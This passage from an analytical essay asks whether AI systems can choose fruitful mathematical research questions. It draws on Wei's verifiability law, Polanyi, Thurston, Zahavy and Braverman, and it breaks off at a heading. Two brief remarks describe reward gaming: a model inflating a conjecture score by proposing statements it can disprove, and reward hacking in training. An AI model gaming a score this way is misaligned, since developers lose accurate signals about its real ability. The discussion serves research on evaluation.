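The law also allows for change, because people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem. The forecast that AI will soon originate research programs depends on somebody finding the equivalent of an answer key for research questions, or a way to do without one.

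### Expensive checks and missing standards

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking is expensive. For example, there is an agreed way to test whether a diet works, but the trial is long and costs a lot. Other tasks are hard to check because people don't agree on what success would be. *Benchmarking Real Work* makes this distinction for software tasks, which can be "fuzzy" because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether someone has reached a clear goal. Cheaper computing can lower the cost of a check but can't settle what people want, so we should expect AI to master tasks with expensive checks sooner than tasks with no agreed standard.

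A question's fruitfulness is hard to check because it takes years of work to find out how much later mathematics the question leads to, and judgment to decide how much of that mathematics is worthwhile.

*LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties for which human judgment is the final standard, which are easy to verify, from properties that depend on facts in the world, which are hard to verify. By that division, a developer could show mathematicians the later work and ask what they think of it, but only once that work exists. A training program could use mathematicians' opinions of a new question as scores today, but those opinions would predict the question's fruitfulness rather than measure it.

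The *extended reading* keeps Wei's law and adds the premise that good choices of question can soon be checked or learned. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes an inference of this kind about AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he describes considering what AI progress in verifiable domains implies for AI research, and he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers soon. For mathematics, there are at least three ways to fill in the added premise, and they have different weaknesses.

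### Trying thousands of questions

If proofs are cheap, a system may not need good judgment about questions. It could generate thousands of them, try to settle each one, pose follow-up questions about whatever it finds, and continue the productive lines of inquiry. This would replace years of waiting with spending on computing. The FrontierMath Erdős test allowed each model a budget of $300 per problem. At that price, 100 follow-up attempts on each of 1,000 questions would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford.

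For this to work, the system must be able to tell whether a line of inquiry is productive. One measure is how many existing open problems a new conjecture would settle, since Lean can check proofs that one conjecture implies another. The Weil conjectures, for example, would have earned credit for implying the Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture. This measure is more promising than counting theorems, because almost any definition has endless consequences and Lean will accept correct proofs of all of them.

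A model could inflate its score on that measure by conjecturing something it can disprove, since in ordinary logic a false statement implies every other statement. Developers could discard any conjecture that a prover refutes. The measure's dependence on questions people already care about would be harder to fix. A definition that opened a new subject might settle no existing problem for years, so it would score nothing.

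Even a fairly good filter could leave people with too much to read. Suppose one candidate question in 1,000 is fruitful, and a filter passes 90% of the fruitful ones and only 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would pass nine fruitful questions and about 500 unfruitful ones, so fewer than 2% of the questions it passed would be fruitful. To raise that share to half, the filter could pass only about one unfruitful question in 1,100. Generating more candidates doesn't improve these proportions.

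The volume matters because a research program started by an AI needs others to take it up. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, writes that an explosion of mathematical output has already begun. He also imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls. He presents this as something that could go wrong if certain trends continue, and says he is optimistic. Still, even if proofs become easier to produce, choosing which work to follow up could remain a bottleneck. The filter has to be good enough to direct other AI systems if they do the follow-up, or to be worth people's time if they do it instead.

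The search would also have to find in months what has sometimes taken people decades. Much of the value of Weil's question came from the definitions that others invented while working on it. In the random sample of recent conjectures that Jenne and colleagues tested, the models' solutions introduced very few new definitions. If that continues, an automated search would tend to abandon questions like Weil's, because their value appears only after someone has invented the right definitions.

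### Learning from past questions

Mathematicians have posed questions for centuries, and we know what became of many of them. A developer could show a model two questions from 1950, ask which one led further, and score its choice against the historical record. This would provide the answer key that new questions lack, and the waiting would already be over. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) uses the same general trick outside mathematics: it turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice ones, so that a program can check the answers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

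The record would need to be a good guide to fruitfulness, but nobody has recorded fruitfulness directly, so developers have to use a *proxy signal*, a measurable stand-in such as citations. Some have already trained models on citations. How much the proxy's errors matter depends on their type.

Suppose a pass-or-fail score is wrong at random with probability ε. The average scores of a good question and a bad one then differ by 1 − 2ε, and the variance of a single score is ε(1 − ε). The number of scores needed to tell good from bad is proportional to

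ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)².

If the error rate rises from 10% to 45%, that number grows about 176-fold. A large enough record could make up for this. Systematic errors are worse. If citations are biased toward fashionable fields, a larger record will just teach the model that bias more reliably.

The historical record is biased in this way, because questions that lead nowhere are seldom well documented. A model trained on it would have many examples of success and few of the failures it needs for comparison. Testing whether such a model has learned to judge questions is also difficult, because the training data of any current language model includes material on étale cohomology, so the model could pick out Weil's conjectures from memory.

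A model that can rank questions must still come up with them. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system of AI agents that work together on research proposals, gets around the lack of a verifiable reward by training each agent against a human example and a list of criteria for its own stage. The paper explains that a single set of criteria for the whole proposal gives weak guidance about which step went wrong and makes *reward hacking* more likely, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that infrequent and hard-to-verify rewards can make training on long tasks stall or collapse.

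Human taste in questions would be enough for this forecast, even if imitating people can't take a model beyond it. An AI-originated program only has to be good enough for others to join. A model that chose questions as well as an ordinary research mathematician could probably start one, because it could pursue many more questions. Learning from the record is therefore the most plausible of the three routes, provided that the systematic errors turn out to be manageable.

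### Carrying skill over from solving

A model may not need special training to choose good questions. People who prove hard theorems usually develop some sense of which questions are good, and a model trained on millions of proofs might do so too. Without special training, its taste would have to come from what Karpathy calls generalization.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, though their open-ended task was conversation, not research. They trained copies of one small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practiced competition mathematics, and a simple program checked its final answers. Another practiced open-ended chat, scored by a *reward model*, a second AI model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The figures below show the percentage of correct answers on the mathematics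 and code tests, and the percentage of the time a judge preferred the model's response to a rival's on the conversation tests.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

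Some skill carried over, since training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the improvement that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. But another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, still didn't close the gap, reaching only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues conclude that checkers don't reward the qualities that make an open-ended response good.

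These results are only indirect evidence about research taste. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may generalize better. But people can say in under a minute which of two chat responses they prefer, so data for a reward model is plentiful. Nothing similar exists for research questions, so the method that worked best here would be the hardest to apply there.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to actual research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

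The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions very similar to those the human authors had taken. They then rejected their own hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, often for the faults the human graders later found, the agents added caveats and continued. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

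People had supplied the questions, so this was not a test of problem selection as a whole. The agents could think of good directions but couldn't tell which ones deserved more work, which resembles the missing "nose" that Gowers noticed in mathematics. This is some evidence against the idea that judgment comes with technical skill. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Repeating one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, though companies have released stronger models since. The researchers also didn't fully agree on why the agents failed. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had become locked into early conclusions.

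A more recent test bears more directly on choosing questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth finding out about AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they object that most attempts to measure progress towards such automation use tasks with easily verified results. In their earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that practice on verifiable tasks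 could speed up narrow kinds of progress, such as making AI systems more efficient, but didn't think it would lead to explosive progress in general.

There is good evidence that a gap exists, but less evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring performance on both kinds of task at different times, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a single round of experiments on two papers. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, which is evidence of a gap but not of its growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of its tests, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so any trend in the gap will be hard to establish. But a forecast about AI-originated programs depends on whether models become good enough at choosing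 questions, which could happen even if their ability to prove things improves faster.

Pass-or-fail verdicts can also hide progress. Suppose someone grades conjectures by checking whether each is precisely stated, is new, survives a computer search for small counterexamples and resists a one-line proof. If a weak model's conjectures are all too vague to pass any of these tests, the grader can't rank them, and it looks as though no verifier could ever train a model to do this task. A better model's conjectures pass some tests and fail others, so the same grader gives them different scores and training can begin to work. The model might go from passing none of the tests to passing three without producing a conjecture that a mathematician would use. Anyone who checked only for useful conjectures would see no improvement until they suddenly appeared.

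This is a good reason not to take today's rejected papers and useless evaluation designs as proof of a permanent limit. But better attempts solve only part of the problem of fruitfulness. A conjecture can pass all four tests and still be unfruitful, and a grader can't tell it from a fruitful one without knowing what work follows from it. Weil's conjectures were precise, new and very hard to prove, yet a trained reviewer overlooked them.

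## Why taste and tacit knowledge might keep a gap open

A reviewer overlooked Weil's conjectures, while Serre and Grothendieck thought them worth years of work. On the taste account, their judgments differed because some mathematicians can recognize a promising question without being able to state a test that would pick it out.

The account supports a forecast about AI only on the further assumption that AI systems lack this judgment and will continue to lack it. One argument is that the judgment is missing from the written record. Another is that people acquire it only through apprenticeship and practice. A third is that coming up with new premises requires a kind of guess that current models do not make. Writers often treat these arguments as one, but each implies a gap of a different length.

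### Judgment without stated rules

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) says that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. He compares this ability to perception. People recognize a familiar face among thousands and usually can't say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray. A cyclist who starts to tip must steer along a curve whose radius depends on speed and the angle of imbalance, but learning the formula doesn't teach anyone to ride.

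According to Polanyi, people rely on clues while attending to something else. A pianist who shifts attention from the music to their fingers may be unable to keep playing. A scientist starting an inquiry likewise has only a vague sense that certain facts belong together, and can't say where that sense came from.

Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension*, in a passage reproduced on the web page *more Meno*, discusses a paradox from Plato that seems to make research impossible. Someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem to solve, and someone who doesn't know can't expect to find it. People do find solutions, so Polanyi concludes that they must know things they cannot tell. The paradox has an easier answer for posed problems, because someone looking for a proof of a stated theorem knows what would count as one. Polanyi's argument is more convincing for problem selection, because nobody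 has a comparable test for which question to ask.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had described this kind of judgment from his own experience several decades earlier, in *L'Invention Mathématique*. He recalls spending fifteen days trying to prove that functions of a certain type could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep, and by morning he had shown that some of them do exist. Later, he went on a geological excursion that made him forget his work. As he stepped onto an omnibus during the trip, he realized that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry.

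Poincaré explained such moments by supposing that the mind unconsciously forms a great many combinations of ideas, nearly all useless, and that only those that appeal to a sense of mathematical beauty become conscious. In his view, anyone can combine ideas, so invention consists in choosing among the combinations. The rules for choosing are "felt rather than formulated", and he could not imagine a machine applying them. He called this explanation a hypothesis, and it rests largely on his own memories. He also noticed that when a sudden idea turned out to be false, it would almost always have been elegant if true, so the sense of beauty he described can favor a wrong idea.

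In a passage quoted by Mars Hill Audio, Polanyi writes that solving a mathematical problem depends at every stage on the same ability to anticipate something hidden that lets a student see the problem in the first place. If Polanyi was right, AI systems that solve hard problems already have some of this ability, so training can supply it. This is a difficulty for the taste account. A defender could reply that fast search and reliable checking make up for poor judgment in solving problems but not in choosing them. That may be true, but the strict reading of the verifiability account gives the same explanation. To predict anything different, the taste account needs its own reasons to think that AI will not acquire the judgment.

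### What mathematicians leave out of their papers

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston objects that the popular picture of mathematicians starting from definitions, stating theorems and proving them "doesn't explain the source of the questions". As a graduate student, he found that specialists relied on many facts for which there might be no written source, and that they knew some published theorems were false. Their knowledge was mainly in people's minds and in their dealings with one another, and documents supported it.

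Much tacit knowledge is lost when mathematicians write it down. Thurston estimates that one specialist can often explain a significant theorem to another in minutes, using gestures, pictures and questions. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, or 15 to 20 pages in a paper that specialists need hours or days to read. He also lists several ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent line, a rate of change, and what a graph looks like under ever stronger microscopes. The differences between them start to vanish once a writer turns each into a precise definition.

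For choosing problems, the most damaging omissions from published papers are probably the abandoned problems. *The meaning of doing mathematics* (2025) points out that papers don't show everything, and that explorations which seem useless may lay the foundation for new questions. Thurston describes a whole subject that people abandoned. Early in his career he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it, though Thurston believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained. Someone who had only the published papers would see a run of strong theorems and then a decline, and could easily infer that the subject had run out of good questions. The advice to stay out was passed on in conversation,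 and we know about it because Thurston later wrote it down.

Thurston had a reason to stress in his essay how much a written proof leaves out. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to an article that criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, which people who cite the essay often forget. But the existence of unwritten knowledge doesn't depend on whether his proofs were complete enough.

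Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, apply a similar argument to AI. They write that today's systems lack taste because they have only limited access to the context that shows where questions come from, what makes them timely and how they fit into a field. If the cause is missing information, models trained on published work should remain poor at choosing questions, however large they become, until they get that information.

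The gap might not last long. Mathematicians could record seminars and publish their abandoned attempts. Some already discuss half-formed ideas with chatbots, as Gowers did, which puts in writing part of what they used to say in an office. AI systems also produce records. OpenAI's attempts on about 4,000 problems must have left thousands of failures that a developer could study. But failing to solve a problem doesn't show that it was a poor question, since a question can be very fruitful even if nobody solves it.

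The argument also predicts a difference between fields. Thurston had the impression that documents capture more of what specialists know in some algebraic subjects than in geometry. If missing records are the main obstacle, AI should become good at choosing questions in those subjects before it does in geometry. A model that had learned only from published mathematics would refute the argument if it chose questions as well as specialists do, in cases where it could not have read how the questions turned out.

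### Apprenticeship and practice

Even if a company collected every seminar recording and discarded notebook, Polanyi would not expect that to be enough. Someone who has memorized a driving manual still has to learn to drive at the wheel. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* explains his view that an apprentice learns a skill by watching a master and imitating the master's efforts, because words can't fully convey it. Polanyi adds that pupils have to discover for themselves something their teacher could not have told them.

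Apprentice mathematicians learn, among other things, which questions other people will care about. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) describes problem choice as resting on the assurance of a "contact of minds" between a mathematician and an audience. Thurston writes that few mathematicians enjoy isolation, and that even someone who is making progress tends to lose enthusiasm for a subject that no colleague cares about. In a 2010 post quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote that mathematics exists only in a living community. An AI system that had read every theorem but never tried to interest anyone in a question might not know which questions people would take up.

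Thurston's own career partly contradicts this. He describes his education as "rather independent and idiosyncratic", with years of learning things on his own, and says this was often a great advantage. His best-known question, the geometrization conjecture, came out of that independence. Roughly, the conjecture is that every three-dimensional space of a certain broad kind breaks up into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. It went against 30 years of trends in topology, and topologists needed a while to understand what it meant and what it was good for. An apprentice who had fully absorbed the field's taste might never have proposed it.

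But Thurston did need practice. He built his intuition for the relevant geometry by working with examples for several years, beginning as an undergraduate. He also needed a community before the conjecture could become a research program. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people, and readers told him that their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin to follow. Thurston could find the question largely alone, but he needed a great deal of contact with other mathematicians to get them to pursue it.

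If judgment comes from practice, the gap should last as long as AI systems don't learn from what happens to the questions they propose. Reinforcement learning on proofs gives a model a lot of practice, but only at proving. The model should get better at choosing questions if it spends months proposing them to the same mathematicians, sees which ones they pursue, and adjusts in response. A person needs years to develop this judgment. A system might need less time if many copies worked with different groups and shared what they learned, although each question would still take time to develop.

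A newly trained model that chose good questions without any such experience would be strong evidence against the apprenticeship argument. If a model began to choose well only after developers gave it seminar recordings and abandoned drafts, that would suggest it had lacked information rather than practice.

### The leap to a new premise

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that current language models are "structurally incapable" of a step that scientific invention requires. He borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone who knows that rain makes streets wet and hears that it rained can conclude that the street is wet, which is *deduction*. Someone who sees wet streets after many rainy days can infer that rain makes streets wet, which is *induction*. Someone who sees a wet street and guesses that it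 rained is using *abduction*, which starts from a surprising fact and guesses at a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it.

Zahavy's main example is Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, observations gave him little reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity acts on agree to about one part in a billion. Physicists knew of one anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which they attributed to an unseen planet. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

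Einstein imagined an observer falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist inside an accelerating box in deep space sees all released objects fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein took the equivalence of acceleration and gravity as a premise. Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and he thinks a model could also find contradictions between existing theories. But he thinks it could not come up with the premise, because Einstein got it by imagining physical experience, and the model has only text.

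Even this argument doesn't imply a permanent gap, because Zahavy expects *world models*, AI systems that simulate an environment in which an agent can act, to supply what is missing. He also says that his proposal is tailored to the physical sciences. He suggests that mathematics may start from something else, such as a search for generality, but he doesn't develop the idea. Thurston's essay lists vision, spatial sense and the sense of motion among the faculties that mathematicians use, so bodily experience might matter in geometry. It is harder to see what it would contribute to a question about finite fields.

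In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) argues that there are several kinds of leap in mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing turned a human activity, a clerk calculating by fixed rules, into a mathematical object. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics and used it to distinguish abstract systems that no known method could tell apart. Évariste Galois wanted to know which polynomial equations have solutions that a formula with roots can express, a question that no list of examples could answer. He assigned each equation a group of permutations of its solutions and showed that the answer depends on the group's structure.

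These cases all involve a new kind of object. Gangloff contrasts them with systems such as AlphaEvolve, which search for better examples of a kind already named in the problem statement. Gangloff thinks that scoring definitions by the mathematics that follows from them would solve only half the difficulty, because somebody must first think of the kind of thing to score. For example, a program that scored open subsets of algebraic shapes would not have found Grothendieck's definition of étale cohomology, because he replaced open subsets with maps.

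If Gangloff is right, more computing power won't close the gap, and it will last until the design of AI systems changes. Gangloff calls this a bet and says it would lose if a system proposed a new category of object whose consequences later proved its worth. That condition is clear, but checking it could take years. Gangloff acknowledges that every definition consists of existing pieces, and only hindsight shows whether one was a new concept or just a new combination. Gangloff suggests that a real concept will turn out to be short and that people will reuse it. Until they do, a skeptic could dismiss any definition from an AI system as recombination.

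The evidence that current models can only recombine is also thin. Gangloff's main evidence is that, as of August 2026, nearly all the headline results from AI systems that chose what to search for were examples or counterexamples. Most of OpenAI's October results were not counterexamples, but they answered posed problems, so they don't bear directly on what systems find when they set their own direction. Gangloff also cites as support that Gowers independently noticed a similar weakness in the models' judgment. But Gowers thought the weakness might disappear within a year or two, which doesn't fit a limit built into the models' design.

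Experiments have so far tested only part of the leap. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides it into four steps and examines two: whether a model will abandon its usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out, and whether it can then find the correct one. Several models did both, but they were given the constraints, whereas Einstein had to propose his own. Outside mathematics, *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as debated, because an AI system called Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses and laboratory work has confirmed some of their predictions. Zahavy could answer that those hypotheses recombined known ideas.

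A mathematical proof that models can't make discoveries would be more decisive, but such a proof can easily rule out discovery by people too. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) shows that assumptions from earlier theoretical work make discovery impossible for any learning algorithm. People learn and make discoveries, so those assumptions are probably wrong. The paper sensibly replaces them with assumptions that allow a narrow frontier of conjectures, where a model can make discoveries but must also assert falsehoods.

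### Could a network learn taste the way it learned Go?

The main objection to the taste account is that neural networks have already learned skills that people could not put into words. Strong players of the board game Go often judge a position at a glance and can only partly explain their judgment. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Training had adjusted the network's parameters until it judged positions well, without anyone writing down rules for doing so.

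This answers Poincaré's doubt about machines, which concerned rules that nobody can state. It also fits Polanyi's own evidence. He describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them electric shocks after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. They had learned something from examples and feedback that they could not put into words, and a neural network learns in much the same way. Whether a machine can learn a skill therefore depends on whether it can get the examples or the feedback, not on whether anyone can articulate the skill.

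Go supplies both. For each position s, the network gives an estimate v(s) between −1 and 1 of how well the player to move will do. When the game is over, the result z is +1 if that player won and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v(s))²

over a huge number of positions. If positions of a certain type led to 70 wins and 30 losses, the best estimate for that type is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. The network can then judge a position at move 50 even though the result arrived 150 moves later. Research taste is also a judgment made long before the result, so delay alone does not make such judgment unlearnable. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing millions of games against itself, with no human games to imitate.

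Defenders of the taste account reply that a game of Go ends with a score and research does not. Tao, in *What is good mathematics?*, gives the best support for this. He lists 21 kinds of mathematical quality, including solving a major problem, explaining a subject well and finding an elegant proof, and he sees no obvious way to rank all mathematics on a single scale. What a field most needs depends on its condition. One field may be short of solved problems, while another has plenty of results and no theory to organize them. Many of the qualities are hard to measure precisely except in hindsight. (On another view, people assign importance instead of discovering it, and then there may be nothing for a score to measure.)

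Research also has no fixed end point at which to score a question's value. Tao gives the example of a question that Paul Erdős and Pál Turán raised about sets of whole numbers: if a set contains a positive share of all whole numbers, must it contain evenly spaced sequences of every length? Endre Szemerédi proved that it must, and his proof contained a lemma about very large graphs that others went on to use in several fields. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof using dynamical systems, which led to many further theorems. Anyone who scored the question on the day Szemerédi finished would have missed most of these later results.

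The reply is strong against the idea that a system could learn taste as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, by playing against itself. A developer would first have to decide what counts as winning. But training doesn't need a perfect ranking of all mathematics, only enough pairs of questions for which people agree that one was better. If Tao's 21 qualities were independent of one another, the chance that one of two random pieces of work beat the other on every count would be

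2 × (1/2)²¹,

or about one in a million. If the qualities always went together, people could rank every pair. Tao observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, and he tentatively suggests that a universal notion of quality may exist after all. To the extent that he is right, even a rough score would carry useful information.

The reply is weaker against learning by imitation, which needs no final score. Native speakers can't fully state the rules of their language, yet language models learned to write fluent sentences from text alone. The original AlphaGo also began by predicting the moves of strong human players. But a record of a Go game includes the loser's mistakes, while the historical record of research questions mostly omits poor choices. Researchers can still measure whether a model can learn enough from that record.

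Success at Go does not weaken Zahavy's argument, because AlphaGo never had to invent a new kind of move. Zahavy notes that when AI systems practice on variations of a chess position or a mathematical problem, fixed rules limit the possible variations. How much this restricts AI in mathematics depends on how often research programs begin with a new kind of object, and several important ones did not. Erdős and Turán asked their question about sets and sequences that mathematicians already understood. Weil also stated his conjectures in existing terms, and the people who later worked on them supplied the new definitions. An AI system that could not make Zahavy's leap might therefore still start a research program by asking a good question in existing terms and leaving others to invent what the answer requires.

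## The view that people decide which mathematics matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, an essay published on 4 December 2026, Mark Braverman of Princeton University writes that a theorem is important because people give it importance. He disputes the assumption behind calling a question good, that its quality is there to find. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, and might even propose good ones, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to us". He would therefore rather mathematicians ask what they want to happen to their subject than what will happen to it.

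Braverman observes that all true theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use, so truth and usefulness can't explain why mathematicians care about a few theorems and ignore the rest. He thinks mathematicians avoided the issue for decades by counting a result as important if it advanced an established goal or overcame a famous obstacle. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Tao made a similar point in a July 2026 lecture. Solving a hard problem used to bring understanding and build a community as well, so nobody had to rank these goals. AI can now achieve one to the detriment of the others, as it did with the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

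The record of later work isn't enough to show how fruitful a question was, because we also have to judge whether that later work matters. For example, the Weil conjectures led to a proof of the Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture. That is true whatever people think of it, so someone might object that some results matter more regardless of opinion. But this assumes that the Ramanujan–Petersson conjecture matters. We can explain why it does by naming something else that follows from it, and so on, but the chain has to end with something people care about for its own sake.

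### An older version of the argument

Edward Huntington, an American mathematician who studied systems of axioms in the early twentieth century, made much the same argument, though not about AI. Venkatesh quotes his example from an algebra of logic in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*. Once someone asks what a(b ∨ c) equals, the axioms allow only the answer ab ∨ ac, but nothing in them requires anyone to ask. Huntington placed the origin of the question, and of definitions, in "the realm of human volition".

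Venkatesh gives an example of a correct definition that hardly anyone would choose. A group is a set whose elements people can multiply and invert under a few simple rules. McCune used a theorem-proving program called OTTER to show that one rule is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

It is easy to check that every group obeys this rule, because everything on the left cancels except u. Deriving the usual rules from this one is much harder, and OTTER's proof takes about 30 lines that are very difficult to follow. Venkatesh says he could never use the definition in a course. The definition describes exactly the same objects as the familiar one, so it is worse only because people can't easily think or teach with it.

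Venkatesh also compares his solution of an olympiad problem with one by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. He worked with remainders after division by a prime number, where most of school algebra still applies. AlphaProof used remainders after division by ab + 1, where a and b are the unknowns in the problem. That number is usually not prime, so ordinary division can fail. Venkatesh suggests that arithmetic with primes stands out to mathematicians partly because it suits human minds. He adds that a trained number theorist can translate between the two approaches fairly easily, which makes the example a modest one.

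An experiment could test how far mathematical concepts depend on human choice. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes building communities of AI agents that develop their own mathematical practices, and comparing the results. If separate communities kept developing the concepts of groups and primes, human choice would seem to matter less than Huntington thought. But agents that had learned from human mathematics would start with human concepts, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

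### What people would keep if AI chose well

Other mathematicians reached conclusions close to Braverman's during 2026, but they want to protect different things. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that the profession should reward *intellectual agency* instead of publication lists and being first. They define intellectual agency as deep understanding, judgment, vision, communication and care for a shared mathematical culture. They expect society to need people to formulate and prioritize questions, but concede that AI "may eventually become better than us at this too". Their case for human mathematicians still holds if that happens, because they think the point of discovering truths is to expand human knowledge.

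In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) counts choosing questions as part of intellectual agency. He distinguishes this agency from a manager's ability to direct machines. Someone who doesn't know a field's mathematics can't tell a natural generalization from an artificial one, however many conjectures a model supplies. Koberda wants universities to keep teaching this judgment even if AI systems acquire it too.

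In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University calls theorems and proofs only the "residue" of mathematical work. He says the product is human understanding, which each reader has to rebuild. He wrote in August that no AI system yet decided which definitions were worth making, but that he knew of nothing that would prevent one from doing so. Even if one did, he argues, "Someone must still recognise a good choice as good".

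The word "recognise" marks a difference from Braverman's view. If mathematicians recognize good choices, they can also miss them, as the reviewer of Weil's paper did. If they instead assign value, it is harder to say what that reviewer got wrong. Braverman could reply that the reviewer failed to anticipate what other mathematicians would value, but then the mistake was a bad prediction, and a machine might make better ones.

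In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) grants the most to AI. He assumes AI systems will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics, and imagines one that can identify what people find interesting, answer their questions and pose more fundamental ones. He still sees a need for human mathematicians, because the system's answers alone would not give anyone understanding. Litt warns against rewarding people for asking questions just because AI is currently weaker at asking them, since AI improves faster than universities adapt. Braverman also wants mathematicians to take responsibility for deciding which questions deserve attention, but his reason doesn't depend on AI being bad at deciding this.

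None of these arguments needs the lasting gap that the taste account predicts.

### Proposing, uptake and authority

When people argue about whether AI will choose research questions, they may mean any of three claims. The Weil conjectures show that some of these claims can be true while others are false, even when a human posed the problem.

| Claim | What would establish it | The same step for Weil's conjectures |
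| --- | --- | --- |
| *Proposing*: AI can propose questions that experts rate highly | Experts rate questions from AI and from people without knowing which are which | One reviewer saw nothing new, while Serre and Grothendieck saw a question worth years of work |
| *Uptake*: mathematicians take those questions up | Several people work on them for years and build on one another's results | Serre, Grothendieck, Artin and others did so from 1958 |
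| *Authority*: AI sets the field's direction | Funders, journals and hiring committees follow an AI system's ranking even when specialists disagree | Weil could not make anyone work on his conjectures |

A mathematician could accept the claim about proposing and reject the claim about authority. She might find a model's conjecture better than her own and spend five years on it. She could still hold that she and her colleagues decide whether the work is worth continuing, and that they may drop it if it stops teaching them anything. This attitude would seem normal if a graduate student had posed the conjecture.

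An AI system can start a research program only if mathematicians work on the questions it raises. It doesn't need the authority to decide which mathematics matters, and high ratings for its questions aren't enough, since mathematicians admire many questions they never work on. Braverman could therefore be entirely right whether AI systems start dozens of research programs or none.

His view changes what we can infer from either outcome. Mathematicians decide which research programs to take up, so a forecast of AI-originated programs is partly a forecast of what mathematicians will do. They might ignore excellent questions because they object to AI or have too many other questions to read. They might also pursue mediocre ones because a company offers money and computing power. The number of programs AI starts will therefore be an imperfect measure of its research taste.

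### If a model can predict what people will value

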